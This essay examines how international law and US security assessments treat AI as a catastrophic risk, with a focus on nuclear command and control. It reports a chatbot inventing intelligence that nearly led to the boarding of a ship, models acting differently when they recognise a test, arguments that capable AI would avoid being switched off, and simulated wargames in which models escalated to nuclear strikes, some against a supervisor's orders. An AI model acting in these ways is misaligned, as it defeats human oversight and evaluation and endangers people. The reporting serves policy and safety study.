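# AI, National Security and Catastrophic Risk: What International Law and Legal Scholarship Contribute

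## Catastrophic risk and the law that applies to military AI

Military AI is software that armed forces use to sort intelligence, find targets, steer weapons and advise commanders. Most of the harm it can do is the ordinary harm of war, such as a strike on the wrong house or a civilian mistaken for a soldier. Security analysts also fear that AI could help cause a worldwide disaster. International law has no treaty written for that danger, but it has general rules on when states may use force, how they must fight, which weapons they may hold and what they owe for the harm they do. Lawyers are still working out how far those rules apply.

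### What counts as a global catastrophe

Global catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that would kill or harm people on a worldwide scale. Authors set different thresholds, often in the millions of deaths. The US Congress defined it in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* (2022) as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", without a numerical threshold. It defined existential risk separately, as the potential for human extinction. Its examples of threats include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, and intentional or accidental dangers from emerging technologies. AI belongs in the last category, although the definitions do not name it.

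Ordinary military harm, such as a missile hitting the wrong apartment block, is limited and leaves courts, hospitals and governments able to investigate, treat the wounded and pay compensation. A global catastrophe reaches people who had no part in the conflict and may destroy the institutions needed for recovery. The same kind of technical fault can cause either, depending on what the machine is connected to. Ebrahim Afsah's *Artificial Intelligence, Law, and National Security* describes how the Soviet Union's automated early-warning system falsely reported an American nuclear attack on the night of 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov disobeyed his orders because he sensed a false alarm.

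Analysts describe five ways AI could lead to catastrophe. AI in nuclear command, control and communications (the sensors, networks and procedures through which leaders detect an attack and order or withhold nuclear use) could raise a false alarm or leave leaders less time to question one. Autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated, could widen a conflict faster than commanders can stop it. Armed groups intent on mass killing could also acquire these weapons. AI models could help someone make and release a biological weapon. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, could run cyber operations that escape their makers' control and disable services that whole populations depend on. Governments racing for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, could be tempted to strike a rival first or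 skip safeguards.

Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, worries most about the nuclear route to catastrophe. She also warns about decision-support systems, which analyse data or recommend actions, such as striking a target, but leave the decision to a person. She fears that commanders under time pressure will accept a recommendation without doing their own detailed analysis, and that their adversaries will speed up to match. She explains how such failures could happen but does not estimate their probability, which is harder to do.

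### The law on the use of force

The law on the use of force sets out when a state may use force against another. Its main text is the United Nations Charter of 1945. Article 2(4) forbids member states to use or threaten force against another state's territory or political independence. The Charter allows two exceptions. The UN Security Council may take or authorise military action to maintain or restore international peace. Under Article 51, a state may also defend itself, alone or with allies, "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the necessary measures. It must report its actions to the Council immediately.

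If one country's tanks cross a neighbour's border, the invader has broken Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, and Article 51 lets the neighbour fight back and a third country come to its aid. But if the neighbour's leaders fire first because their warning software wrongly reports incoming missiles, Article 51, on its plain words, does not cover the launch. No armed attack has occurred, even if the mistake was honest. Lawyers have long disputed whether a state may strike first when an attack is clearly imminent, and that dispute matters for proposals to sabotage a rival's AI projects.

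### International humanitarian law

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs how states and armed groups fight, including who and what they may attack. It applies to both sides regardless of who started the war, so a state with a sound claim of self-defence can still break it. Many of its rules on attack are in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions.

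The law's three main principles can all be illustrated with a drone that patrols a road and attacks any vehicle whose outline matches an enemy supply truck.

- Distinction (Article 48) means that the parties must at all times tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and direct their operations only against military objectives. If the drone cannot tell the truck from a school bus, its users cannot meet that duty. Article 51(4) also bans attacks with any weapon that its users cannot direct at a specific military objective.
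- Proportionality (Article 51(5)(b)) rules out an attack when the expected civilian loss would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". If a lone truck has parked outside a full clinic, the attacker may have to let it go.
- Precautions (Article 57) require the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. The attacker must also call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that civilian losses would be excessive. If a bus pulls in behind the truck after launch, there has to be some way to stop the drone.

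Article 36 applies before any battle. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". According to the *new weapons factsheet* from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes this body of law, states must complete this review before they deploy the weapon. A serious review of the drone would cover how often its recognition software errs, and in what light, weather and traffic. But Article 36 prescribes no test and no outside inspector, so each state judges its own weapon. A later software update may also change the behaviour that the reviewers approved.

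Garcia argues that the three principles demand contextual understanding and ethical judgement, which current AI systems lack. Better systems could weaken that argument. But the legal duty to verify a target falls on the people who plan or decide on the attack, so the test is whether they can meet it with the tool they have. This is why there is a debate over human control, the requirement that people make or can effectively govern a decision to use force. States and scholars dispute its exact content.

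Humanitarian law is poorly suited to global catastrophe because its central rules require harm to be assessed one attack at a time. A few provisions address larger damage. Article 35 prohibits methods of warfare expected to cause severe, lasting and widespread damage to the natural environment. Article 56 prohibits attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, with narrow exceptions, when an attack could release dangerous forces and cause severe civilian losses. Most of this law applies only during armed conflict, so a laboratory accident or an escaped computer program in peacetime falls under other rules.

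### Arms control

Arms control consists of agreed limits on making, holding or using weapons, usually with some way to check compliance. Humanitarian law mostly regulates how soldiers use weapons, whereas an arms control treaty can prevent them from having the weapons at all. The two overlap in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons of 1980, whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, as the Turkish news outlet Anews explained in November 2026. For example, parties to the laser protocol agreed not to use lasers designed to blind people permanently.

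Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Inspectors can count missiles and satellites can photograph silos, but there is much less to count in software. Garcia points out that armed forces can adapt civilian tools such as facial recognition and predictive analytics, and that states guard their military AI too closely for rivals to judge their intentions. Each side then assumes the worst and builds accordingly, leading to the arms race that arms control should prevent.

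### State responsibility

Once harm has happened, the rules of state responsibility determine when an act counts as a state's own and what that state then owes. The standard text is *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Its articles are not a treaty, but lawyers generally accept most of them as customary law.

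A state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The conduct of soldiers, ministers and other state organs is attributable to the state even when they exceed their authority or ignore instructions. Private conduct is attributable in fewer cases, chiefly when people act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or when the state later adopts their conduct as its own. So if a naval drone crew sinks a foreign fishing boat against orders, the crew's state is responsible. If a private company's AI agent shuts down a foreign port, the company's home state is not responsible for the company's conduct unless one of those cases applies.

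The home state may still be responsible for its own failure to act, since a wrongful act can be an omission. Due diligence is a state's duty to take reasonable steps to stop others from using its territory to harm other states. States disagree about how far that duty binds them in cyberspace.

Garcia describes an "accountability gap" when AI systems cause harm. The gap looks narrower for states than the phrase suggests, because an army is an organ of the state and its use of a machine is therefore the state's conduct. Responsibility is harder to establish when a system malfunctions, since it may be unclear whether anyone breached an obligation. Individual guilt is also harder to establish, because criminal law usually ties it to what a person knew and intended.

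A state that breaches international law must end the breach if it is continuing and make full reparation, through restitution, compensation or an acknowledgement such as an apology. The injured state may take countermeasures, which suspend some of its own obligations towards the wrongdoer but may not involve armed force. When a state breaches an obligation owed to the international community as a whole, any other state may demand that it stop, a rule that suits worldwide dangers. Reparation is a poor remedy for such dangers because it comes after the damage, and no state could compensate others for a nuclear war.

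### How rules come to bind states

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever title they give it. A government often signs a treaty first and ratifies it later. Ratification is one of the formal acts by which a state consents to the treaty's obligations. Once the state has consented and the treaty is in force, it must perform the treaty in good faith. Under the Convention, it may not use its domestic law to justify failing to do so.

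States that have not joined Additional Protocol I do not take on its duties. By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, and Israel and India never signed it.

The rules on attack still bind those three countries, because customary international law applies to states whether or not they have signed a treaty. The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018) sets out a two-part test for a customary rule. States must follow a general practice that is widespread, representative and consistent, and they must do so from a sense of legal right or obligation. For example, a customary rule might exist if every nuclear power kept the launch decision in human hands because it believed the law required this,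 but not if they all did so only out of prudence.

Customary international law requires no minimum period of practice, so a rule on military AI could form quickly. The conduct of private companies does not count as practice, so an AI laboratory's safety policy cannot create custom, however many rivals copy it. Silence can be evidence that states accept a practice as law, but only if they were in a position to react, and they can hardly react to a secret weapons programme. A state that objects clearly and persistently while a rule is forming is not bound by it for as long as it maintains the objection.

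Under the United Nations Charter, member states must carry out the decisions of the Security Council. Those decisions need nine of fifteen votes and, except on procedure, the agreement of all five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each of the five can therefore block a binding measure against itself. In the General Assembly every member has one vote, but on peace and security the Assembly can only make recommendations, which need a two-thirds majority of those voting. According to Garcia, 165 states backed a resolution on military AI in November 2024 and two opposed it. As a recommendation, the resolution did not legally bind the states that backed it.

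According to the International Law Commission, a General Assembly resolution cannot create customary international law by itself, but it may provide evidence of what states accept as law or help a rule to develop. A resolution can also start negotiations on a treaty, which would bind the states that join.

Outside the UN, governments also adopt political declarations and sets of principles that create expectations but no legal duty. More than 50 states have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy. Garcia notes that these states face no penalty for ignoring it.

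Many arms control talks, including the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, adopt a text only if no state objects. Any participant can therefore block a new agreement and leave the existing law unchanged. In the General Assembly, by contrast, 129 of the 193 members could adopt a resolution on peace and security even if the other 64 voted against it.

States tolerate the rule because a treaty binds only the states that join it, and a ban without the weapon's main owners may change little. Garcia makes this point about moving the talks to the Assembly, where more states would have a say but the major military powers might not sign up. A treaty without those powers would still bind its members and could, in time, contribute to customary international law. But the states whose weapons prompted the treaty would probably be persistent objectors, and so exempt from the new custom.

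### What legal scholars do

Legal scholars cannot make international law, but the International Law Commission treats the teachings of leading writers as a "subsidiary means" of finding out what the rules are. Treaty texts are short and often old, so much depends on interpretation. The chapter *Charter of the United Nations 1945* draws on the drafting history of Article 51 to argue that its drafters meant to preserve an existing right of self-defence. The article *The development of new anti-personnel weapons* (2017) presents the weapons review in Article 36 as codifying an older customary duty to carry out the law in good faith. If that is right, the duty also applies to the United States and other states outside the Protocol. An argument from good faith alone does not settle the question, because the answer depends on what those states do and why.

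Afsah quotes Judge James Baker's warning of "a dangerous nonchalance" among officials responsible for managing AI's effects on security. Garcia finds no universally accepted framework for assessing the risks of military AI and little openness about its development. She proposes confidence-building measures, which are steps rivals take to reassure one another, and permanent bodies for cooperation.

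Other scholars draft rules, which can be slow work even when the rules concern only legal method and require no one to give up weapons. The International Law Commission's *Identification of customary international law* records that the Commission appointed Michael Wood in 2012 to lead its project on custom, sent a first full draft to governments for comment in 2016 and adopted sixteen conclusions in 2018. The General Assembly took note of the conclusions that December and encouraged states to circulate them widely.

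## How security analysts assess AI as a catastrophic risk

In December 2022, the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which ordered federal officials to study catastrophic risks. A national legislature can order such a study straight away, whereas international rules can take years to write.

### What the 2022 Act requires

Under the Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) must coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk. They must involve senior officials from across the government, including officials from the State and Energy departments and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The Secretary had to report to four committees of Congress by 23 December 2023 and must send them a new report every ten years.

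Congress requires each report to contain expert estimates of the total catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. For individual threats, the Secretary has to give such figures only "where reasonably feasible and credible". Each report must also list threats of very low likelihood, explain the assessment's limitations, and forecast whether the risk will rise or fall over ten years.

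Much of the rest of the Act concerns relief after a disaster. The Secretary must add to the government's emergency plans a strategy for meeting people's basic needs, even if critical infrastructure stays offline for a long time. The Act also calls for a national exercise to test that strategy. *Senate Report 117-254* summarises an earlier version of the bill, in which a committee would have carried out the assessment and reported on whether the government could keep functioning through each kind of catastrophe.

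All these duties fall on federal officials. They do not restrict how a company trains a model or how the armed forces use one, and they do not bind other countries. The Act makes officials examine the danger and report to Congress on a fixed timetable. But the reports are ten years apart, a long interval for a technology that changes as fast as AI, and the second is not due until December 2033.

### RAND's assessment of 2024

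The department and FEMA gave the research to a centre that RAND, a policy research organisation, runs for the government. The resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), covers six hazards: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. The RAND team took the "emerging technologies" in the Act to mean AI and synthetic biology (the engineering of organisms), and covered synthetic biology under pandemics. They reviewed unclassified literature and did not run experiments.

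The team looked at four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, instability in society, and the loss of human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings. An event that killed few people but brought governments and economies to a halt could therefore still be a catastrophe. Measuring only deaths would miss some of the outcomes analysts fear from AI, such as people losing their say over important decisions.

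Willis and colleagues give AI its own chapter but treat it mainly as something that makes other dangers worse. Their examples are nuclear war, deliberate pandemics and climate change, the last of which a misaligned system (one that pursues goals its makers did not intend) could worsen by consuming too many resources. They also consider harm from AI in its own right, including the disruption of governments, economies and infrastructure, and expect that AI could pose entirely new risks in the longer term.

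The six hazards differ greatly in how much is known about their likelihood. Willis and colleagues estimated that an asteroid about three kilometres wide hits the Earth roughly once every ten million years, and that a supervolcano erupts about once every 15,000. They found published estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war this century ranging from negligible to more than 80%. They gave no figure for AI, calling its likelihood "deeply uncertain". They said that it depended on human decisions, and found little empirical evidence or rigorous modelling of it.

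The analysts had two main reasons for not building the assessment around probabilities. The evidence for many of the hazards was too thin, and polling experts would not fix this when the danger was new. The hazards also arise in such different ways that a single scale would hide more than it revealed. The analysts instead described how each catastrophe might unfold and where someone could intervene. They added that low confidence in an assessment means new findings could easily change it, not that the catastrophe is unlikely.

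The analysts therefore could not supply everything Congress had ordered. The Act requires a 30-year estimate of total risk, without exception, but Willis and colleagues did not include it in the list of tasks they took on. They were also inconsistent about how the risk from AI would change. They wrote that the uncertainties made it hard to determine any change over the next decade, but marked the risk as "Increasing" in a table. They seem to have expected a rise but been unable to say how large or fast it would be.

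The analysts gave little advice that the Act's relief provisions could use in an AI disaster. For the other five hazards, they suggested ways to respond and recover, such as stockpiling food or developing medical treatments faster. For AI, they wrote that this step was "not applicable" because nobody knew what form the disaster would take. Their options for AI all come before that stage, and include human oversight of high-risk decisions, monitoring after release, the ability to withdraw a faulty system and a pause in development until safety protocols exist.

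### The US threat assessment of 2026

The US intelligence agencies' Annual Threat Assessment covers dangers to the United States, whereas RAND looked for dangers to civilisation. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence published the latest assessment on 18 March 2026, according to its *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026).

US intelligence agencies call AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" (quoted in The Defense Post's *AI Tops National Security Threat List in 2026 US Intel Report*) and warn that adversaries are using it to increase their military power, cyber capabilities and global influence. According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), the agencies also discuss AI in combat and economic competition but leave out disinformation. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026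 US Annual Threat Assessment*, sees a shift towards treating AI, quantum computing and advanced chips as the main components of national power, with China as the chief competitor. A commentary in The National Interest (2026) welcomes the section on technology but criticises the agencies for hedging on more pressing matters, such as specific cyber operations already under way.

The assessment is good evidence that officials rank AI high among their security concerns, but weaker evidence that AI could cause a worldwide disaster, since a rival could use AI to gain a military or economic advantage without endangering civilisation. Competition between states links the two concerns, because a government that sees AI as a main source of national power has a reason to develop it faster and to distrust any treaty that would slow it down.

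### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Analysts who cannot put a probability on a danger still need some way to break it down. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a formula that is already common in US security agencies:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Scientists from the wartime atomic bomb project founded the Federation, a think tank, in 1945. More than 300 people attended the workshops behind its report, which came out in May 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, funded the work.

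Threat means the people who might cause harm, and their intentions and abilities. Vulnerability means the weaknesses that let them succeed, whether in software, institutions or human judgement. Consequence is the harm that follows. Separating these parts of risk helps identify different ways to reduce it. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of polio vaccination, which made people far less vulnerable even though the virus still exists. Hotlines between nuclear powers made leaders less vulnerable to misreading each other, while treaties limiting arsenals aimed to reduce the consequences of a war.

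AI can raise all three factors at once by giving attackers new abilities, making the systems they attack more complex and harder to understand, and leaving defenders less time to respond.

A hypothetical example shows what the formula can hide. Suppose a government faces two dangers in the coming year. The first is an attack with an engineered disease. There is a 1% chance that someone attempts it and, if they do, a 10% chance that it succeeds and kills ten million people. The second is an AI-assisted attack on a power grid. There is a 50% chance that someone attempts it and, if they do, a 50% chance that it succeeds and kills 40,000 people.

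| Invented danger | Threat | Vulnerability | Deaths if it succeeds | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered disease | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Attack on the grid | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40,000 | 10,000 |

The totals match, but the two dangers call for different policies. If the odds stayed the same for ten years, the grid would have about a 94% chance of suffering at least one successful attack. Regulators could study what went wrong, order repairs and check whether they worked. The chance of a successful disease attack over the same decade is only about 1%, so the government would probably have no attack to learn from and could not safely wait for one. It would do better to stop attempts early and prepare treatments in advance. Its estimate would also be sensitive to small errors. If the true chance of an attempt were 2% instead of 1%, expected deaths would double to 20,000,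 and ten years without an attack would do almost nothing to reveal the mistake.

A deeper problem is that the formula gives the wrong answer when its factors depend on each other. Suppose that the grid's software has a serious flaw in half of all years. Attackers notice, so in those years an attempt is 90% likely and has a 90% chance of success. In the other years both figures are 10%. The averages are still 50% and 50%, and multiplying them gives the same 10,000 expected deaths a year. But the years with the flaw average 32,400 deaths and the others 400, so the true average is 16,400. The formula leaves out more than a third of the deaths because it treats the attackers' decision as unrelated to the flaw that attracted them.

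An adversary who adapts can also undo the benefit of a defence. For example, a country might have two equally weak grids, one in the north and one in the south. There is a 50% chance that attackers strike in a given year, and they are equally likely to choose either grid. If an attack has the same 50% chance of success and a successful one kills 40,000 people, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year. The government then strengthens the northern grid, cutting the chance that an attack there succeeds to 10%. If the attackers still chose between the grids at random, expected deaths would fall to 6,000. If they always chose the southern grid instead, expected deaths would return to 10,000 despite the government's spending.

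The Federation of American Scientists accepts these limits and calls the formula a heuristic, not a literal equation. It adds that a difficulty specific to AI is that threat and vulnerability can be hard to separate. If weak oversight causes people to lose control of a powerful system, the vulnerability has produced the threat.

Accidents also fit the formula badly, because they may not involve an attacker. The Federation of American Scientists uses two older theories to analyse them. Normal accident theory holds that some systems are so complex and tightly connected that small faults will sometimes combine and spread faster than operators can stop them. High-reliability theory, which is more optimistic, grew out of studies of aircraft carriers, nuclear power plants and air traffic control, where disciplined staff run hazardous systems safely for long periods. It is unclear whether this discipline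 would carry over to AI, which often involves many organisations, can act faster than people can intervene and is hard even for its developers to interpret.

### Drone swarms and nuclear weapons

Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, asked whether military AI could cause a global catastrophe. They defined a global catastrophe as at least one million deaths across several regions of the world, within a period of minutes to several years. Earlier writers had suggested that 10,000 deaths would be too few and ten million would be enough. The exact threshold matters more for military AI than for an asteroid strike, because some plausible military AI scenarios fall close to it.

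The analysts first considered swarms of autonomous weapons and judged them unlikely to cause a catastrophe in the near term, because manufacturers could not produce enough of them and swarms cost too much to compete with existing weapons of mass destruction. For example, if one drone in ten hypothetically killed one person, an attacker would need ten million drones to reach the threshold of one million deaths, as well as the means to launch them in several parts of the world.

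Maas and colleagues saw a significantly higher potential for catastrophe where AI and nuclear weapons intersect. The warheads already exist, so nobody has to manufacture a new means of mass killing. Willis and colleagues warned that a nuclear war could directly kill hundreds of millions of people. AI would only have to contribute to a decision to launch, for example through a false alarm. This is a more plausible route to a million deaths, but the risk is hard to measure because the evidence comes from near misses and simulated crises.

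Cheap mass production could overturn the verdict on swarms. Maas and colleagues wrote before 2025, so their judgement depends on what factories could make then, and at what price. Their threshold also counts deaths that accumulate over several years, so steady production during a long war could matter as much as one huge attack. The verdict on nuclear weapons would be less severe if states kept AI away from launch decisions, or if good evidence showed that AI helped officers catch more false alarms than it caused.

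The chapter also gives reasons to expect slower change than armed forces promise in their strategies. Many early uses of military AI were in logistics and training. Armed forces struggle to buy from technology companies, and an embarrassing accident can make them less enthusiastic about the technology. Politics can also limit the spread of a weapon, as it did with blinding lasers and radiological weapons. States used law as one of their tools in those cases, so a weapon's spread depends partly on what governments agree to.

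### The sceptical view and the cost of waiting

People who disagree about catastrophe often disagree about what AI is. The Federation of American Scientists sorts them into three groups.

Those who hold the "mirage" view think that companies, investors and commentators have oversold a limited technology. They compare it with cryptocurrencies and with earlier waves of AI enthusiasm that ended in disappointment. They believe talk of superintelligence sustains investment and distracts officials from fraud, bias, the exploitation of workers and public bodies' purchases of systems that do not work.

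Supporters of the "normal technology" view expect AI to matter as much as electricity or steam power, but to spread over decades as organisations learn to use it. They expect people to remain in charge throughout, and they think the main dangers are that people will trust unreliable systems too much and that less skilled attackers will gain new abilities.

The "autonomous power" view is that AI systems may come to act for themselves. Its supporters point to AI's rapid progress in software engineering and the prospect that it could speed up its own development. They also argue that a capable system with almost any ambitious goal would have reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. If they are right, an AI system could cause a catastrophe without a human attacker.

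The Federation of American Scientists bases most of its analysis on the "normal technology" and "autonomous power" views, because it thinks global risks are clearest from these perspectives. This choice arguably assumes part of what is in dispute.

Sceptics of catastrophic AI risk have some good evidence. In 2024, RAND found little empirical support for estimates of AI catastrophe. High test scores can also mislead, because a model that answers virology questions well may not be able to help someone carry out an attack. Trials that measure what people can do with AI's help are a better guide. But some models behave differently when they recognise a test, so a reassuring result may not show how they will behave in use.

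The Federation of American Scientists answers the sceptics with the "evidence dilemma", a phrase it borrows from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. AI's abilities change quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to gather. Governments that act early may lock in rules that are weak or aimed at the wrong problem, but if they wait for proof, the harm may already be irreversible. The Federation also draws on Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, who argued that security officials should plan for their predictions to fail.

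This is a sound argument against waiting for certainty, but it does not show that any particular catastrophe is likely. On its own, it could justify precautions against almost anything, so the drawbacks of each precaution have to count as well. Some measures have few drawbacks and are useful whichever view is right. The Federation of American Scientists suggests better testing, more openness about what systems can do and government staff who can independently judge companies' claims. Testing would expose both the faulty products that worry sceptics and the dangerous abilities that worry everyone else. A pause in development, which RAND listed among its options, is harder to defend because, if the sceptics are right, it would delay useful tools without preventing a disaster.

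## Human control over nuclear weapons

Maas and colleagues saw more potential for catastrophe in combining AI with nuclear weapons than in drone swarms. The leaders of several nuclear-armed states have said that they will leave the launch decision to people, which is the obvious safeguard. But AI is more likely to be used in the long chain of work before that decision, when staff establish whether an attack is under way and what their leader could do about it.

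### From the sensor to the launch order

Early-warning satellites detect the heat of rising missiles, and ground radars track the missiles later in their flight. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast can arrive much sooner. AI could help staff tell a missile from a forest fire or from sunlight on high clouds, the cause of the Soviet false alarm of 1983. But nobody has recordings of a nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to train the software on tests and simulations, and could not be sure how it would perform in a real attack.

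Intelligence analysts work more slowly, studying photographs, intercepted messages and submarine movements to judge what a rival intends. Their conclusions affect how leaders interpret a later alarm. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN, describes an error at this stage. In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

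Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* summarises how CNN's sources explained the mistake. An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air, when officials looked more closely and discovered where the claim had come from.

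This account comes from unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. If it is accurate, human review worked, but only after several people had acted on the report. The standard format probably made the chatbot's guess look like checked intelligence. The officials also had time to look again because a ship moves slowly. They would not have had that time with a missile.

Planners prepare the attack options that a leader would see in a crisis. AI could match weapons to targets, estimate casualties and predict how an enemy would respond. A president with ten minutes to decide is likely to choose from the options presented, so software that ranks them could influence the choice without making it.

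Communications networks link sensors to command posts and the leader to advisers, and they carry the final order to the crews. AI could route messages around damaged equipment or detect intruders. It could also block a genuine message by mistake. An enemy could use AI to imitate an adviser's voice, although authentication codes make a launch order much harder to fake.

At the launch stage, crews check the order against their codes and carry it out. Automating this work would remove the last people who could refuse. The idea is older than modern AI. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on a launch order if an attack had killed its leaders, but by most accounts a few officers in a bunker still had to approve the launch.

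AI can affect these stages without being part of the nuclear system. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a Pentagon strategy called Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which aims to connect sensors and commanders across the armed forces. AI's main role is to sort and analyse incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. One of the strategy's five priorities is to bring nuclear command, control and communications into the same network. An error in conventional intelligence could then reach the people who advise on nuclear use.

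### Why a person at the end may not be enough

A simple invented example shows how hard it is to interpret an alarm. Suppose that a real attack comes on 1 day in 1,000,000. The warning system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000. Over a million days it would detect 0.99 attacks on average and raise about 100 false alarms. The chance that any one alarm is real is therefore

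0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 100) ≈ 1%

An officer who knows only that the system detects 99% of attacks might feel nearly sure that an alarm is real, even though it is almost certainly false. Changing the assumptions shows which improvements would help.

| Invented case | Real alarms per million days | False alarms per million days | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 0.99 | 100 | 1% |
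| Perfect detection | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Ten times fewer false alarms | 0.99 | 10 | 9% |
| Two independent systems must agree | 0.98 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Two systems must agree, but their false alarms coincide one time in ten | 0.98 | 10 | 9% |
| Original system in a crisis, with an attack on 1 day in 1,000 | 990 | 100 | 91% |

Better detection makes almost no difference because nearly all the alarms are false. A second system helps enormously if it is independent, because both would have to fail on the same day. The benefit largely disappears if the two systems share a weakness, as they might if the same AI model interpreted data from both satellites and radars. Combining data from many sensors is one of the main things armed forces want AI to do, so they could lose this protection without noticing.

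An attack is more likely in a crisis, so leaders would be right to take an alarm more seriously. But in the last row of the table, about one alarm in eleven is still false, and a leader who responded to a false alarm with nuclear weapons would start a nuclear war.

Independent evidence has exposed false alarms before. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command showed a large Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no sign of an attack and stood down within minutes. In 1983, Petrov doubted his computer partly because it showed only five missiles, and he expected a real first strike to involve many more.

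People are a less useful check on a machine when they show automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Patriot air defence system shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the system worked largely automatically and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. The operators were present throughout but had little time and no good reason to overrule the system.

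Some of CNN's sources saw the same habit among intelligence staff, with younger analysts more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny. Officials also said the US government had no single standard for checking the tools' output. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments set clear limits. (The Trump administration calls AI "SI", for "super intelligence".) But Liao also said concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war were still lacking.

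Despite these problems, armed forces may still have reason to use AI in early warning. Software that recognised a faulty sensor, or cut false alarms tenfold, would give officers better grounds for waiting. But the software must not fail at the same time as the system it checks, and officers need enough time to look at the evidence themselves.

### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have used games to study how AI might behave as an adviser or a decision-maker. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games against each other. Payne wrote seven scenarios, which varied in whether there was a deadline, whether the stakes were equally high for both sides, and whether the sides had an incentive to strike first.

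The models chose their moves from a ladder of 30 options, each with a severity score. Ten were nuclear. Announcing that nuclear weapons were "under consideration" scored 125, a tactical nuclear strike on a military target scored 450, and an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres scored 1,000.

Press reports gave the main result as 95%, which is the share of games (20 of 21) in which at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon (one for battlefield targets). All-out nuclear war was rare. The figure counts games, so it does not measure how often the models chose nuclear weapons on each turn. Payne also found that threats more often led the other side to escalate than to back down, and that no model chose to give in or withdraw.

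The experiment shows that capable models can treat limited nuclear use as an ordinary move, and that their safety training did not reliably stop them. This matters if an officer asks such a model to rank options. But the experiment does not estimate the likelihood of nuclear war, because Payne built every scenario around a crisis and made a third of the options nuclear. The models may have recognised that they were in a game in which nobody could die, and they played against each other, so the results do not show whether human leaders would have been more restrained. A different prompt or a newer model could also change the outcome.

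Earlier studies used models that are now obsolete. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, acted as national decision-makers and all escalated to some degree. Most of their actions were peaceful, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear ones. In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with human experts in wargames and found that they behaved differently. In 2025, Xu and colleagues tested 12 models and found that some disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched simulated nuclear strikes. Similar results from different models and designs are more persuasive than any single percentage, although all of them come from simulations. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends the tests to decisions about acquiring and limiting nuclear weapons.

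### What governments have promised

At a 2022 conference on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" could extend the promise beyond the launch to early warning and intelligence.

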